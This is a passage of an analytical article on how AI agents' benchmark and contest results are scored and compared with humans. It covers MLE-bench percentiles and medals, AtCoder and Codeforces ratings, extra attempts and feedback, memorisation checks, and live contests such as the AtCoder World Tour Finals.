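Plain AIDE won twice as many golds as Fusion, but the two tied on total medals, and Fusion's mean percentile was 10 points higher. Ko and colleagues base their conclusions on mean percentile. Their argument for this choice is strong for the agents they tested, which ran on a model with only 9 billion parameters and usually finished well short of a medal.

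Most of Fusion's lead over plain AIDE in mean percentile (47.2 to 36.9) comes from the attempts in which plain AIDE submitted nothing valid and scored zero. Among valid submissions, the lead shrinks to about 2 points, and even that comparison is rough because the two sets of valid submissions don't cover the same contests equally. Fusion was much better at producing a valid file and perhaps slightly better at machine learning. Both matter to anyone who wants an agent to work unattended, but a mean percentile mixes them, and readers will probably assume the gap reflects the quality of the predictions.

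Percentiles are also less useful for strong agents. In a contest with 1,300 teams, climbing from 60th place to 12th turns silver into gold but adds 3.7 points to the percentile, the same as climbing from 1,000th to 952nd. Now that the best agents win medals in 70% of MLE-bench contests, many of their percentiles must lie between 90 and 100, where the difference between a good entry and a winning one hardly changes an average. Medals are more useful in that range, while the percentile together with the share of valid submissions is better for weak agents.

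### More golds than bronzes

Gold was the most common medal for all six combinations of model and harness that Chan and colleagues tested in the original MLE-bench results, though one would expect the hardest medal to be the rarest. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, won gold in 9.4% of its attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%. Over 16 runs through 75 contests, that is roughly 113 golds, 49 silvers and 41 bronzes, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Fang and colleagues likewise report six golds and two silvers for MLZero.

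Small contests give gold to a larger share of teams, but that can't be the whole explanation. The table compares o1-preview with the human teams in one small and one large contest, using Kaggle's cut-offs and ignoring ties.

| Result | o1-preview | Human teams, field of 50 | Human teams, field of 3,330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 9.4% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Silver | 4.1% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Bronze | 3.4% | 20% | 5% |
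| Above the median, no medal | 12.5% | 10% | 40% |
| At or below the median, or invalid | 70.6% | 50% | 50% |

In a contest of any size, human teams win at least as many bronzes as silvers and at least as many silvers as golds. An agent that performed like a team picked at random from each leaderboard would therefore not be expected to win more golds than bronzes, whatever the mix of contest sizes. o1-preview instead usually won gold when it won a medal, even though it usually failed to beat the median team.

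Crowded thresholds would partly explain this. If the bronze and gold thresholds are almost the same score, few submissions can land between them, and in the cactus contest none can. But crowding explains only why silvers and bronzes are scarce, not why an agent passes the gold threshold. Jigsaw is about as crowded as a contest can be without ties at the top, and none of the 18 submissions that Ko and colleagues made there won a medal.

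The cactus contest also has limited weight. Each of the 75 contests contributes at most 1.3 percentage points to the gold rate, so even winning gold in every cactus attempt would account for only 1.3 of the 9.4 points. But a handful of unusual leaderboards could explain the whole 5.3-point gap between o1-preview's gold and silver rates, since four contests would contribute that much if the agent won gold in them every time.

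Chan and colleagues give medal colours only as totals, so readers can't tell from their paper which leaderboards each colour came from. The nearest substitute is the results of Ko and colleagues, which come from weaker models but cover the easy group of contests that supplied about 60% of o1-preview's medals. Among their medals, leaving out the Detecting Insults contest cuts the golds from 31 of 67 to 14 of 50, which removes the excess of gold.

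MLZero and the OpenHands agent both scored far above the gold threshold in that contest, so crowding was not the cause. They presumably did so well because they could use language models that the original entrants did not have. This explanation would fit Chan and colleagues' finding that agents won medals mainly in contests that ended between 2013 and 2022 and struggled with later ones, although they add that the later contests are often harder. Leaks or remembered solutions could also put an agent ahead of the whole field.

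Ko and colleagues' agents won 15 medals in a contest on predicting the properties of materials and 14 in the pizza contest, but no golds in either. In the pizza contest, the suspect gold threshold was far above the silver one. So the colour of an agent's medal often depends more on how scores are spread across the leaderboard than on how well the agent did. Crowding probably explains some of the missing silvers and bronzes in o1-preview's record, but its golds most likely came from a few contests where newer methods beat every human competitor.

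### Who are the humans?

An agent that beats 60% of a leaderboard has beaten 60% of the teams that chose to enter one contest. Those teams are not a sample of data scientists or of any other profession. Some work for months and others upload one file and never return, but each counts as one entry.

Weak entrants raise everyone else's result. Suppose 950 beginners had joined the 50 teams in Detecting Insults and all finished below them. With the same predictions, the team in 25th place would have moved from the 50th percentile to the 97.5th, and from no medal to silver. Twelve teams would have won gold instead of five. Kaggle's sliding scale reduces this effect for gold but does not remove it, and nothing reduces it for percentiles.

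Scores are a poor guide to how many beginners a field contains. The median team in the pizza contest did little better than guessing. Most of the 462 teams may have made little effort, in which case beating the median means very little. But if the outcome was nearly unpredictable without the leak, beating the median may be a respectable result.

Leaderboards also rank teams rather than individuals. Team members can divide the work and combine their models, and at least some contests let teams merge late. Chan and colleagues reproduce the rules of a 2019 contest on the properties of molecules, which allowed mergers until a week before the final deadline. A gold threshold can therefore reflect the combined work of several strong competitors who started out separately. An agent that does better than 90% of teams could be better than more or less than 90% of people, since a single beginner also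 counts as a team.

The strength of the field also differs from contest to contest. Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level*, presented Agent K, a data science agent built largely at Huawei. In a revised version of the paper, they point out that a place in the top 5% is much harder to earn in a prominent contest full of Grandmasters than in an obscure one, and that contests without medals attract a different level of commitment. They estimate a field's strength from the average rating of its medallists, where a rating summarises a competitor's results over many contests. This correction is sensible, and anyone who averages percentiles over contests could use something similar, because an unweighted average treats the 60th percentile among students as equal to the 60th percentile among professionals.

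### Agents at Grandmaster level

Grosnit and colleagues claimed in the title of their 2024 paper that their system, Agent K, had reached a level equivalent to Kaggle Grandmaster. They credited it with six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals, and the Grandmaster title requires five golds. Agent K submitted its predictions to Kaggle, so unlike most MLE-bench entries, it was scored on the original test data.

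Agent K's medal count covers community, playground and featured contests, according to a footnote. Featured contests are the prestigious ones with prize money. Many of the others give no medals, so Grosnit and colleagues worked out which medal Agent K's rank would have earned if those contests awarded them. They applied the same rule to the human participants, which makes the comparison with those people fairer. But human Grandmasters earned their title from official medals only, so six golds under the looser rule do not meet the standard for that title.

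Readers can check how much this matters in the revised paper, which lists official and inferred medals separately. It covers 81 contests, and Agent K's record is now better overall.

| | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests that awarded medals | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Contests that did not | 5 | 4 | 12 |

Agent K has nine golds across all its contests, well above the five needed to qualify as a Grandmaster, but only four in contests that awarded medals. Its medal-level results in the other contests include one in a house-price contest with 6,999 participants that, judging by its name, belonged to a machine learning course. In a field that size, the top 699 places would earn at least a bronze. That may be a decent result against a class of learners, but it wouldn't count toward becoming a Grandmaster.

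The 2024 paper also contains evidence against its own title. Grosnit and colleagues rated Agent K against 5,856 people who had entered some of the same contests. It came in the top 38%, which they describe as comparable to an Expert, two levels below Grandmaster. They add that its rating fell within the middle half of the Grandmasters' ratings, so at least a quarter of the Grandmasters in the pool rated no higher than an agent that ranked below more than 2,000 people. Perhaps the Grandmasters entered these contests early in their careers or did not try very hard. Whatever the reason, matching them there is weak evidence of matching them at their best. In the revised paper, Agent K reaches the top 18% of a pool of 7,311 people, slightly above the median for Masters, the level below Grandmaster. That is an impressive result for an agent, and a more believable description of its ability than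 the medal count.

Chan and colleagues were more careful with a similar comparison. They gave three caveats about o1-preview's seven golds: some of their contests did not award medals, they had altered the data and grading slightly, and the agent often had newer technology than the human entrants. All three are serious. The first also applies to Agent K, and the third probably explains many of the golds.

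A title based on a medal count, such as Grandmaster, ignores failures. At a gold rate of 9.4%, an agent needs about 53 contests to collect five golds, and a developer with enough computers can run all 53 in a day. A person can enter far fewer and will pick the ones that suit their skills. Chan and colleagues mention that only nine people have won medals in 75 Kaggle contests, to show how demanding a perfect score on their benchmark would be. But those nine chose their contests and could enter more whenever they missed a medal, so their totals are not success rates over a fixed list. A fairer comparison would look at the success rates of a Grandmaster and an agent in contests they both entered.

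## Can an agent be given a contest rating?

A rating combines an entrant's results over many contests and, unlike medals and percentiles, gives more credit for beating strong opponents than weak ones. Chess federations and programming contest sites publish ratings for thousands of people, so a developer who computes one for an agent can see which people rank just above and below it. But the formulas were designed for human competitors, and some of them handle failures in a way that works for people but overrates agents.

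### From chess games to contest places

Most contest ratings descend from the system that Arpad Elo designed for chess. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the share of games that A should win against B (counting a draw as half a win) is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings should each win half of their games against each other. A player rated 100 points higher should win 64%, one rated 200 points higher 76%, and one rated 400 points higher 91%, or ten games for every one lost. With a gap of 800 points, the odds are a hundred to one. Only the gap matters, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change these odds. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and an unexpected result moves more points than an expected one.

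A programming contest has no individual games. The sites treat it as if every entrant had played every other, with the higher place counting as a win, and they convert the place into a number called a performance. This is the rating at which a player would have been expected to finish exactly there. The Chinese contest site ACGO, which modelled its system on that of the Japanese site AtCoder, finds the performance X of the entrant in place r by solving

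Σ 1 / (1 + 6^((X − Ai) / 400)) = r − 0.5

where Ai is the average past performance of entrant i, with recent contests weighted more heavily. Each term is the probability that entrant i finishes ahead of someone with strength X, so the sum is the number of people expected to finish ahead. The 0.5 is there because the list includes the entrant, who counts as half a win against themselves.

In an invented contest with 1,000 entrants who all have a past average of 1,200, the formula gives these performances.

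| Place | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1st | 2,897 |
| 21st | 2,063 |
| 154th | 1,581 |
| 500th | 1,200 |

Real fields contain some very strong players, and finishing near them earns a higher rating than the table shows. The constants also differ between sites, so a rating of 2,000 on one site is not the same as 2,000 on another. ACGO's formula has a 6 where Elo's has a 10, so a gap of 400 points there means odds of six to one. The Korean site solved.ac uses 10, according to its *Arena Rating System*. With a 10, 21st place in the table would give a rating of 1,872.

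### From performances to a rating

In the AtCoder Heuristic Contests (AHC), entrants write programs for problems whose best possible solution nobody can compute, such as choosing 50 of 1,000 food deliveries and finding a short route through them. Short contests last about four hours and long ones a week or two, and each draws about 1,000 people.

In the announcement of an early contest in the series, AtCoder told entrants that a poor result would not lower their rating, so the rating cannot be a simple average of performances. User-published code in *AHC rating calculation* (siman-man, 2023) shows how such a rating can work. For each performance p, it adds p and a series of reduced copies to a list: p − 502, p − 796, p − 1,004 and so on (the jth entry, counting p as the first, is p − 724.5 × ln j). It then sorts the whole list from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average in which each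 entry counts 17% less than the one above it.

The copies stop a newcomer from getting a high rating after one lucky day. Someone who performs at level p every time has a rating of about p − 1,000 after one contest, p − 256 after five and p − 83 after ten. After that, bad results hardly matter because they go to the bottom of the list, where the weights are close to zero. For example, an entrant who performs at 1,260 in each of 40 contests has a rating of 1,260, while one who performs at 1,000 in 39 contests and at 2,400 in the last has a rating of 1,506, despite averaging only 1,035.

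AtCoder's rule makes sense for people, who choose when to compete and whether to submit. If the rating were an average, a player having a bad day could protect it by submitting nothing, and the published ratings would be averages over good days. Under the actual rule, a bad result doesn't lower the rating, so players have no reason to hide one and can try risky ideas that will probably fail but might win.

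AtCoder changed the rules at the start of 2025. According to *AHC's New Rating System*, performances now lose value as they age, and in 2025 a short contest had half the weight of a long one. A rating can therefore fall over time, although a bad contest still does little damage.

### One model above and below the average human

AtCoder and the company Sakana AI turned 40 of these contests into a benchmark for AI systems. The benchmark scores a retrospective entry by looking up the performance AtCoder gave for the agent's place on the old leaderboard (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025, *ALE-Bench*). It then computes both a plain average and an AtCoder rating from the 40 performances.

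The two measures give conflicting results for OpenAI's o3-high, the best model that Imajuku and colleagues tested without extended refinement. In those tests, a model had up to five attempts to produce a working program and then had to stop. The human column covers AtCoder users who had entered at least five contests.

| | o3-high | Average human |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 1,044 | 1,260 |
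| Contests with a performance of 1,600 or more | 5% | 23.8% |
| Contests with a performance of 2,000 or more | 0% | 8.5% |
| Rating | 1,456 | 1,414 |

o3-high had a slightly better rating than the average human, but its average performance was clearly worse, and a much smaller share of its attempts produced good results.

The number of attempts probably explains most of this. o3-high entered all 40 contests and reached 1,600 in two of them. People rated between 1,400 and 1,500 had entered about 14 contests on average and reached 1,600 in 20.8% of those, or about three each. The rating measures good results, and the model had nearly the same number as these people, but it needed almost three times as many contests to get them.

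The same pattern appears in a stronger set-up, in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high refined its programs for up to four hours per problem. Its rating of 2,104 put it in the top 11.8% of users, while its average performance of 1,520 put it in the top 22.3%. Imajuku and colleagues compared the model with people rated between 2,050 and 2,150.

| | o4-mini-high | People with a similar rating |
|---|---|---|
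| Average performance | 1,520 | 1,653 |
| Performance of 1,600 or more | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| Performance of 2,000 or more | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Performance of 2,400 or more | 5.0% | 4.0% |

The model had outstanding results about as often as these people did, but solid results much less often. Its share of performances above 1,600 was closer to that of people rated between 1,600 and 1,700.

Imajuku and colleagues publish all 40 performances, so anyone can check how little the bad ones affect the rating. The formula in siman-man's code gives o4-mini-high a rating of about 2,190, slightly above the published one, presumably because the published rating uses the 2025 rules. If the model had scored zero in its 20 worst contests, its average performance would have dropped from 1,520 to 913, but its rating under that formula would have dropped by less than one point. Those worse results would matter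 to a company that wanted an agent to plan its deliveries.

Imajuku and colleagues strongly recommend reporting AI systems' average performance and the spread of their results. They argue, correctly, that one exceptional contest can inflate an agent's rating, and that an agent attempting a fixed list of problems needs no incentive to take part because it can't skip any. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the benchmark's results, also shows average performance by default.

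An average has its own weakness, since a trivial fault can lower it a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro had performances of 123 and −70 in two of the contests. Imajuku and colleagues traced its very low results to programs that ran almost up to the time limit, for example 1.98 seconds out of 2. These programs exceeded the limit in a few test cases, which reduced the whole score to zero. Without those two contests, the model's average would have been about 1,422 instead of 1,352. Whether the penalty is fair depends on whether the reader cares about the model's ideas or about programs that work. AtCoder applies the same rule to human contestants, who learn to leave a time margin.

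### The effect of a shorter list

Ratings also change with the number of contests included. ALE-Bench has a "lite" version with ten of the 40 contests, chosen to be varied and fairly hard. Imajuku and colleagues recomputed the results for those ten using the programs from the full benchmark.

| | Average, 40 contests | Average, 10 contests | Rating, 40 contests | Rating, 10 contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
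| o4-mini-high | 1,520 | 1,411 | 2,104 | 1,386 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,352 | 1,198 | 1,960 | 1,195 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,217 | 1,016 | 1,636 | 990 |

The programs were the same, but o4-mini-high's average performance fell by 109 points and its rating fell by 718, moving it from the top 11.8% of users by rating to the top 48.2%. Part of the drop comes from the harder problems and the rest from the rating formula, since the shorter list contains none of the model's six best results and ten contests leave fewer chances for a lucky result. An agent's rating is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how many contests it is based on.

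Even the average is uncertain. The 40 performances of o4-mini-high range from 791 to 2,545, with a standard deviation of about 410 points. If the contests were a random sample of such problems, the standard error would be about 65 points for an average over 40 contests and about 205 for an average over four. A developer who tests an agent on four contests could easily get an average of 1,300 or 1,700 for the same agent. Imajuku and colleagues argue that results vary little by chance because luck evens out over hours of trial and error. This may be true within a contest, although they could not measure it because they ran each set-up only once, but it does not reduce the large differences between contests.

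The harness matters here as much as it does on Kaggle. Sakana AI built its own harness, ALE-Agent, which gives the model advice about standard techniques and develops many candidate programs in parallel. On the ten lite contests, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 903 with the general-purpose harness OpenHands, 1,198 with simple refinement and 1,879 with ALE-Agent. An average of 1,879 would rank in the top 6.8% of human users. ALE-Agent cost about $100 per problem, compared with $3 for OpenHands and $11 for simple refinement.

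All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), updated on March 21, 2026, uses a different procedure for newer models. In its basic set-up, a model produces 15 versions of a program, and the leaderboard counts the one with the median score on 50 local test cases, which measures a typical attempt. In their four-hour runs, Imajuku and colleagues submitted the best version found, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

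### First place and 66th place

ALE-Agent has also competed live, with AtCoder's permission, under the account name fishylene. An early version finished 154th in AHC046, with a performance of 1,915. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent finished 21st in AHC047 on May 18, 2025, in the top 2% of more than 1,000 entrants.

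It won AHC058 on December 14, 2025, ahead of 804 people. The contest lasted four hours and asked for a production plan involving machines that build other machines. According to Sakana AI, the agent made its first submission two hours in, went straight to the top, and fought a close contest with the eventual runner-up, using a search method that the problem's author had not expected. It called GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview almost 4,800 times between them, and the whole attempt cost about $1,300. The company describes this as the first known win by an AI agent in a major optimisation programming contest held in real time. (An OpenAI agent had come second in AtCoder's world championship earlier that year.)

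Even after beating everyone in the field, ALE-Agent had a calculated rating of 2,592, which would have placed it 66th among active users. AtCoder had about 6,100 active users in this series in the spring of 2025, so 66th is in about the top 1%.

A single win is compatible with that. If a field contains eleven other entrants exactly as strong as the agent, each of the twelve should win about one contest in twelve. ALE-Agent won one of the thirteen contests from AHC046 to AHC058. Sakana AI acknowledges that AI "does not always rival or surpass top humans", although in the same announcement it presents the result as evidence that agents can match them.

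The rating may also be too low because the agent was a newcomer, and the formula lowers newcomers' ratings. Short contests also had half weight in 2025. If the rest of the formula still worked as in siman-man's code, ten short contests with equally good results would have counted as five, and the rating would have been 256 points below the agent's real level instead of 83. The opposite happened to o3-high, whose rating was based on 40 contests.

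The ALE-Agent account's rating of 2,592 also mixes the results of several different systems. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring and on two newer models in December, and Sakana AI had also changed the harness by then. People improve too, but seldom that much in seven months. The system that won in December may have been considerably better than the rating indicates.

Its strength probably also varies with contest length. On the lite benchmark, the 2025 version of ALE-Agent averaged 2,285 in the short contests and 1,474 in the long ones, whereas people average about the same in both. Sakana AI explains that a person might revise a program a dozen times in four hours, while its agent generates hundreds or thousands of candidates. In a two-week contest, people have time to develop more sophisticated solutions, and the agent's advantage shrinks. A win in a four-hour contest therefore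 gives little reason to expect one in a long contest, at least for agents of that generation.

### Ratings from Codeforces

Developers of language models often quote a rating from Codeforces. It is the largest site for programming contests in which each problem has an exact answer and a program either passes all the tests or fails. There are two main ways to compute such a rating.

The benchmark CodeElo rates a model by how it would have placed in past contests. It has the model attempt the problems of a finished contest, ranks the result in the human standings, and converts that rank into a rating for the contest with an equation like the one above. The final rating is the average over all contests, so bad contests count in full, unlike in AtCoder's heuristic series.

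LiveCodeBench Pro treats each problem as an opponent. Codeforces gives its problems difficulty ratings on the same scale as its players, and someone rated 1,600 should solve about half of the problems rated 1,600. If a model solves eight out of ten such problems, its rating follows from Elo's formula:

1,600 + 400 × log10(0.8 / 0.2) = 1,841

This method needs no leaderboard, and it can combine problems from many contests. But with ten problems the result is very rough. Solving seven would have given a rating of 1,747 and solving nine would have given 1,982, so each problem is worth about 100 to 140 points. With 100 problems, of which the model solves 80, solving one more adds only 11 points.

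People's results also vary widely from one contest to the next. *Analyzing rating formulas*, by a Codeforces competitor, describes a performance above 2,500 in one contest followed by one 1,000 points lower. A rating based on only one or two contests should therefore be treated with caution, whether it belongs to a person or a model. A developer who quotes a Codeforces rating to four digits should say how many contests or problems it came from and give an error range.

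### The ceiling

In the hypothetical field of 1,000 equal entrants, first place corresponds to a rating of 2,897, whether the winner won narrowly or had twice the runner-up's score. Because no place is higher than first, an agent that won every contest in such fields would approach a rating of 2,897 and stay there, even if it later became ten times better.

The ceiling rises with the number of entrants. First place among 100 of the same entrants is worth 2,382, and among 2,000 it is worth 3,052, so an agent could gain 670 points by submitting the same program to a more popular contest. The ceiling also rises with the strength of the entrants. One competitor's record in AtCoder's algorithm contests, whose problems have exact answers, includes a first place worth 4,479. Some sites also set an explicit limit. Solved.ac caps performance at 3,400 in the hardest contests and 1,800 in the easiest.

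Once an agent regularly beats every human entrant, its rating is only a lower bound on its strength. A single win does not establish even that, because it may have been luck. The method that treats problems as opponents has the same limitation. It gives a model that solves ten out of ten problems a rating of 1,600 + 400 × log10(1 / 0), which is infinite. To get a finite number, the developer must assume which ratings are plausible, and that assumption largely determines the result.

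Heuristic contests are a partial solution, because their raw scores can keep rising after an agent has passed every human. Imajuku and colleagues point out that agents could keep competing with each other on the same problems. Elo's formula could extend the human scale upwards. If agent B beats agent A ten times for every loss, and A's rating against people is 2,900, B's would be 3,300.

That step assumes that whatever makes B better than A also makes B better against people. This assumption holds reasonably well in chess, but two agents built on the same model might produce nearly identical programs, and one could win almost every time by a tiny margin. The formula would then rate them hundreds of points apart, although a human competitor would find them equally hard to beat.

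## Did the agent and the humans face the same contest?

A medal or rating compares an agent with people fairly only if both did the same task under similar conditions. In a retrospective entry, they usually did not. Human contestants often had weeks where the agent had a day. But they could not start over eight times and report the best result, or read the winners' write-ups before they began. Researchers have measured how much some of these differences affect an agent's results by changing one condition and running the agent again.

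### More hours and more attempts

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of extra time by running GPT-4o in the AIDE harness for 100 hours per contest instead of 24 and raising the limit on candidate solutions tenfold. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added the rest slowly. The medal count sometimes fell because AIDE can only estimate which candidate is best, and it sometimes replaced a medal-winning one with a worse one.

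Extra attempts helped more. Chan and colleagues measured their effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a contest wins a medal. If an agent has made n attempts and c of them won medals, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain no medal. An agent that won medals in 4 of 36 attempts has a pass@1 of 11% and a pass@6 of 53%. Averaged over the 75 contests, o1-preview went from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight.

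The results for GPT-4o allow a rough comparison between one long run and several short ones.

| GPT-4o with AIDE | Total hours per contest | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 24 hours | 24 | 8.7% |
| One attempt of 100 hours | 100 | 11.8% |
| Best of six attempts of 24 hours | 144 | 17.0% |

Six fresh starts did better than one long run, even allowing for the extra hours. But pass@k counts a contest as a success if any attempt won a medal, which amounts to choosing the best attempt after seeing the final grades. A Kaggle team has to choose before the private leaderboard appears. So o1-preview's pass@8 score of 34.1% is an upper limit on what a developer could have achieved by running it eight times and submitting one result.

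Luck explains only part of the agent's record. If o1-preview had had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every contest, eight attempts would have produced a medal in 77% of them. The actual figure was less than half that, so the agent must have had a good chance in some contests and almost none in many others.

The number of attempts mattered far more at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in 2024, and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that it scored 213 points under that limit. With the limit raised to 10,000, it scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*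 (2026) puts the official result at the 49th percentile, so the higher limit moved the same system from an average result to a gold-medal score. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems under the 50-submission limit.

### Hardware and money

The number of graphics processors made no measurable difference to how often GPT-4o won medals on MLE-bench. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts on the standard machine with one graphics processor, 9.1% with none and 10.2% with two, differences within sampling error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two graphics processors and found no attempt to use the second. Kaggle contestants get a free graphics processor with somewhat less memory than the one in MLE-bench, and many also use their own machines.

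The result probably reflects GPT-4o's limitations. An agent that can spread its work over many processors should benefit from them, and the system NVIDIA ran on the 2026 olympiad problems used hundreds.

Spending more on the model doesn't guarantee more medals either. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, report that their agent Praxist won 60 medals in the 75 MLE-bench contests, 49 of them gold, for $3,054 in model costs, or about $41 per contest. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, won 55 medals, 34 of them gold, for $38,370, or about $512 per contest. The comparison comes from the team that built Praxist, but a twelvefold difference in cost is large enough that medal rates should be reported with costs.

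### Feedback during the contest

At five scored submissions a day, a Kaggle team could make about 450 over three months, while an agent on MLE-bench normally gets no scores at all. (Some developers give their agents scores from the test data itself, which creates the opposite problem, discussed in the next section.)

Olympiad results show how much feedback can matter. Contestants at the IOI see how many points each submission earned on each part of a problem, and their final score adds up their best result on each part across all submissions. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared contestants' scores with those of an AI system that submitted one program at a time and got no feedback. On the problem Prisoner Challenge, the system came within about 10 points of the average gold medallist. On two others, Message and Migrations, it scored below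 the average contestant and less than half as much as the average gold medallist. The researchers warn that the conditions differed too much to compare the scores directly.

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA measured what a single submission leaves out. They tested Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC on the IOI 2025 problems, where a gold medal required at least 438.3 points.

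| Submissions per problem | Feedback between them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 304 |
| 10, selected from up to 200 candidates | none | 343.9 |
| 50, in five rounds of 10 | scores from earlier rounds | 502.0 |
| 200 | none | 505 |

The model scored 134 points below the gold threshold with one submission and 64 points above it with as many submissions as humans were allowed. The last two rows suggest that feedback can replace a large number of attempts, since 50 submissions with feedback did as well as 200 without. Selection explains part of this result, though, because the 50 were chosen from up to 1,000 candidates.

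A low score from an agent that had no feedback is therefore weak evidence that people are better at the task. The size of the effect could be quite different on Kaggle, because contestants there can also test their models on part of the training data.

### Solutions the model may remember

Kaggle winners often publish their methods after a contest, and language models learn from web text. An agent working on a finished contest may therefore be recalling a winning method when it seems to be inventing one. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this in two ways.

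In the first, they measured how familiar the model was with each contest. A language model tends to assign higher probability to text it saw in training, so they computed the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. If memory drove the results, the agent should have done better in contests with more familiar pages, but they found no correlation between familiarity and performance.

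The second test used hand-rewritten versions of all 75 contest descriptions, with the contest's name and every reference to Kaggle removed. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

Chan and colleagues say that these tests do not rule out subtler effects or guarantee anything about future models. They consider the reuse of general strategies especially hard to detect, because an agent can copy a winner's idea without copying any code. They also mention that GPT-4's base model, given the first few rows of data from Kaggle's Titanic contest, could reproduce several more. The second test had standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points, so it could have missed a two-point effect, equal to about a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. An agent might also still recognise a disguised contest from its data files.

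The bigger limitation now is that the test that found no memorised solutions was run on GPT-4o, which won a medal in about one in twelve attempts. The agents that win medals in four in five attempts run on much newer models, trained on later text, so the GPT-4o result doesn't show that those models haven't memorised solutions.

A better check is to use problems that did not exist when the model was trained. The results of Ficek and colleagues allow a rough version of this check. They kept the IOI 2025 problems out of the examples they used to specialise their model, but the general-purpose models they built on might have been trained on those problems. The organisers had not yet released the 2026 problems when the team first ran its system on them, so no model could have been trained on them. The team's standard method averaged 502 points on the 2025 problems and 522 on the 2026 problems.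 Among human contestants, the gold threshold fell from 438 to 361, so the new problems were probably harder for people. A system that had relied on memorised solutions in 2025 should have lost points in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the team also improved the model's training between the two contests, but it gives no sign that memorisation inflated the 2025 score.

### New test data, old leaderboard

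For contests with a rebuilt test set, Chan and colleagues checked that the sample submission scored about the same on the old and new data. They expect agents' scores to be comparable with those on the leaderboard, especially on average.

In a single contest, chance can still decide the medal. If the log loss on individual images in the iceberg contest had a standard deviation of 0.3 (an assumed figure), the average over the 321 test images would have a standard error of about 0.017. The agent in the earlier example beat the gold threshold by less than 0.004, so the same program could easily have missed gold with another random draw of images. One medal is therefore weak evidence, though such errors should largely cancel over 75 contests.

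The new split also leaves the agent with less training data than the human teams had. In the iceberg contest, it learns from 1,283 images, while the human teams had all 1,604.

It is harder to adjust for newer methods, because nobody can rerun a 2013 contest with the same entrants and present-day software. Chan and colleagues based their difficulty labels on what an engineer could do today, so the labels show whether a contest has become easy, but they do not correct the old leaderboard. The alternative is to have people and agents work on the same problem at the same time, with the same tools.

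### Equal hours in RE-Bench

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, published RE-Bench in November 2024. It recruited people to attempt the same tasks as the agents instead of using an existing leaderboard. RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering, such as making code for a graphics processor run faster. Humans and agents both start from a working solution that leaves plenty of room for improvement. The starting solution scores 0, a strong reference solution scores 1, and an entrant who beats the reference scores more than 1.

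METR recruited 61 human experts from its professional network, job applicants and graduate students in machine learning. They were a selected group, but none of them quit after a single submission, as many Kaggle entrants do. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, scoring above 0 in 82% of them and matching or beating the reference solution in 24%.

METR compared people and agents at equal total time per task. An entrant could spend that time on one attempt or split it among several and keep the best. With 32 hours, a person's result was the best of four eight-hour attempts, while an agent could make more, shorter attempts.

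| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

Whether the agents or the experts did better depended on the time limit. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so they found the easy improvements while the experts were still learning the problem. The experts then made better use of the remaining hours. If METR had used only a two-hour limit or only a 32-hour limit, it would have reported a clear winner and missed the reversal.

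The experts were working to an eight-hour deadline, so their results after two hours may understate what they could do in a two-hour contest. The 32-hour human result is the best of four separate days, mostly by different people, whereas one person working for 32 hours could build on what they learned on the first day. Even with equal hours, an agent that works ten times as fast as a person can try far more ideas.

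The agents in this comparison ran on models from 2024. A year later, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent still did relatively better in short programming contests than in long ones. But by 2026, an agent had beaten some of the best programmers in the world over two days.

### Live entries

That happened at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Tokyo for about a dozen of the site's highest-ranked programmers. The heuristic division sets one open-ended optimisation problem, and the algorithm division sets several problems with exact answers. OpenAI sponsored the event in 2025 and 2026, and both times entered an agent in an exhibition match against the finalists. The table gives the conditions and results of these matches and of NVIDIA's run on the IOI 2026 problems.

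| Contest | Time for both sides | Submission rules | Agent's score | Best human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder 2025, heuristic | 10 hours | at least 5 minutes apart | 1.65 trillion | 1.81 trillion |
| AtCoder 2026, heuristic | two days | at least 5 minutes apart, none overnight | close to the maximum of 50 billion | about a seventh of the agent's |
| AtCoder 2026, algorithm | 7 hours | 5-minute penalty per wrong attempt, used only to break ties | 8,300 | 4,300 |
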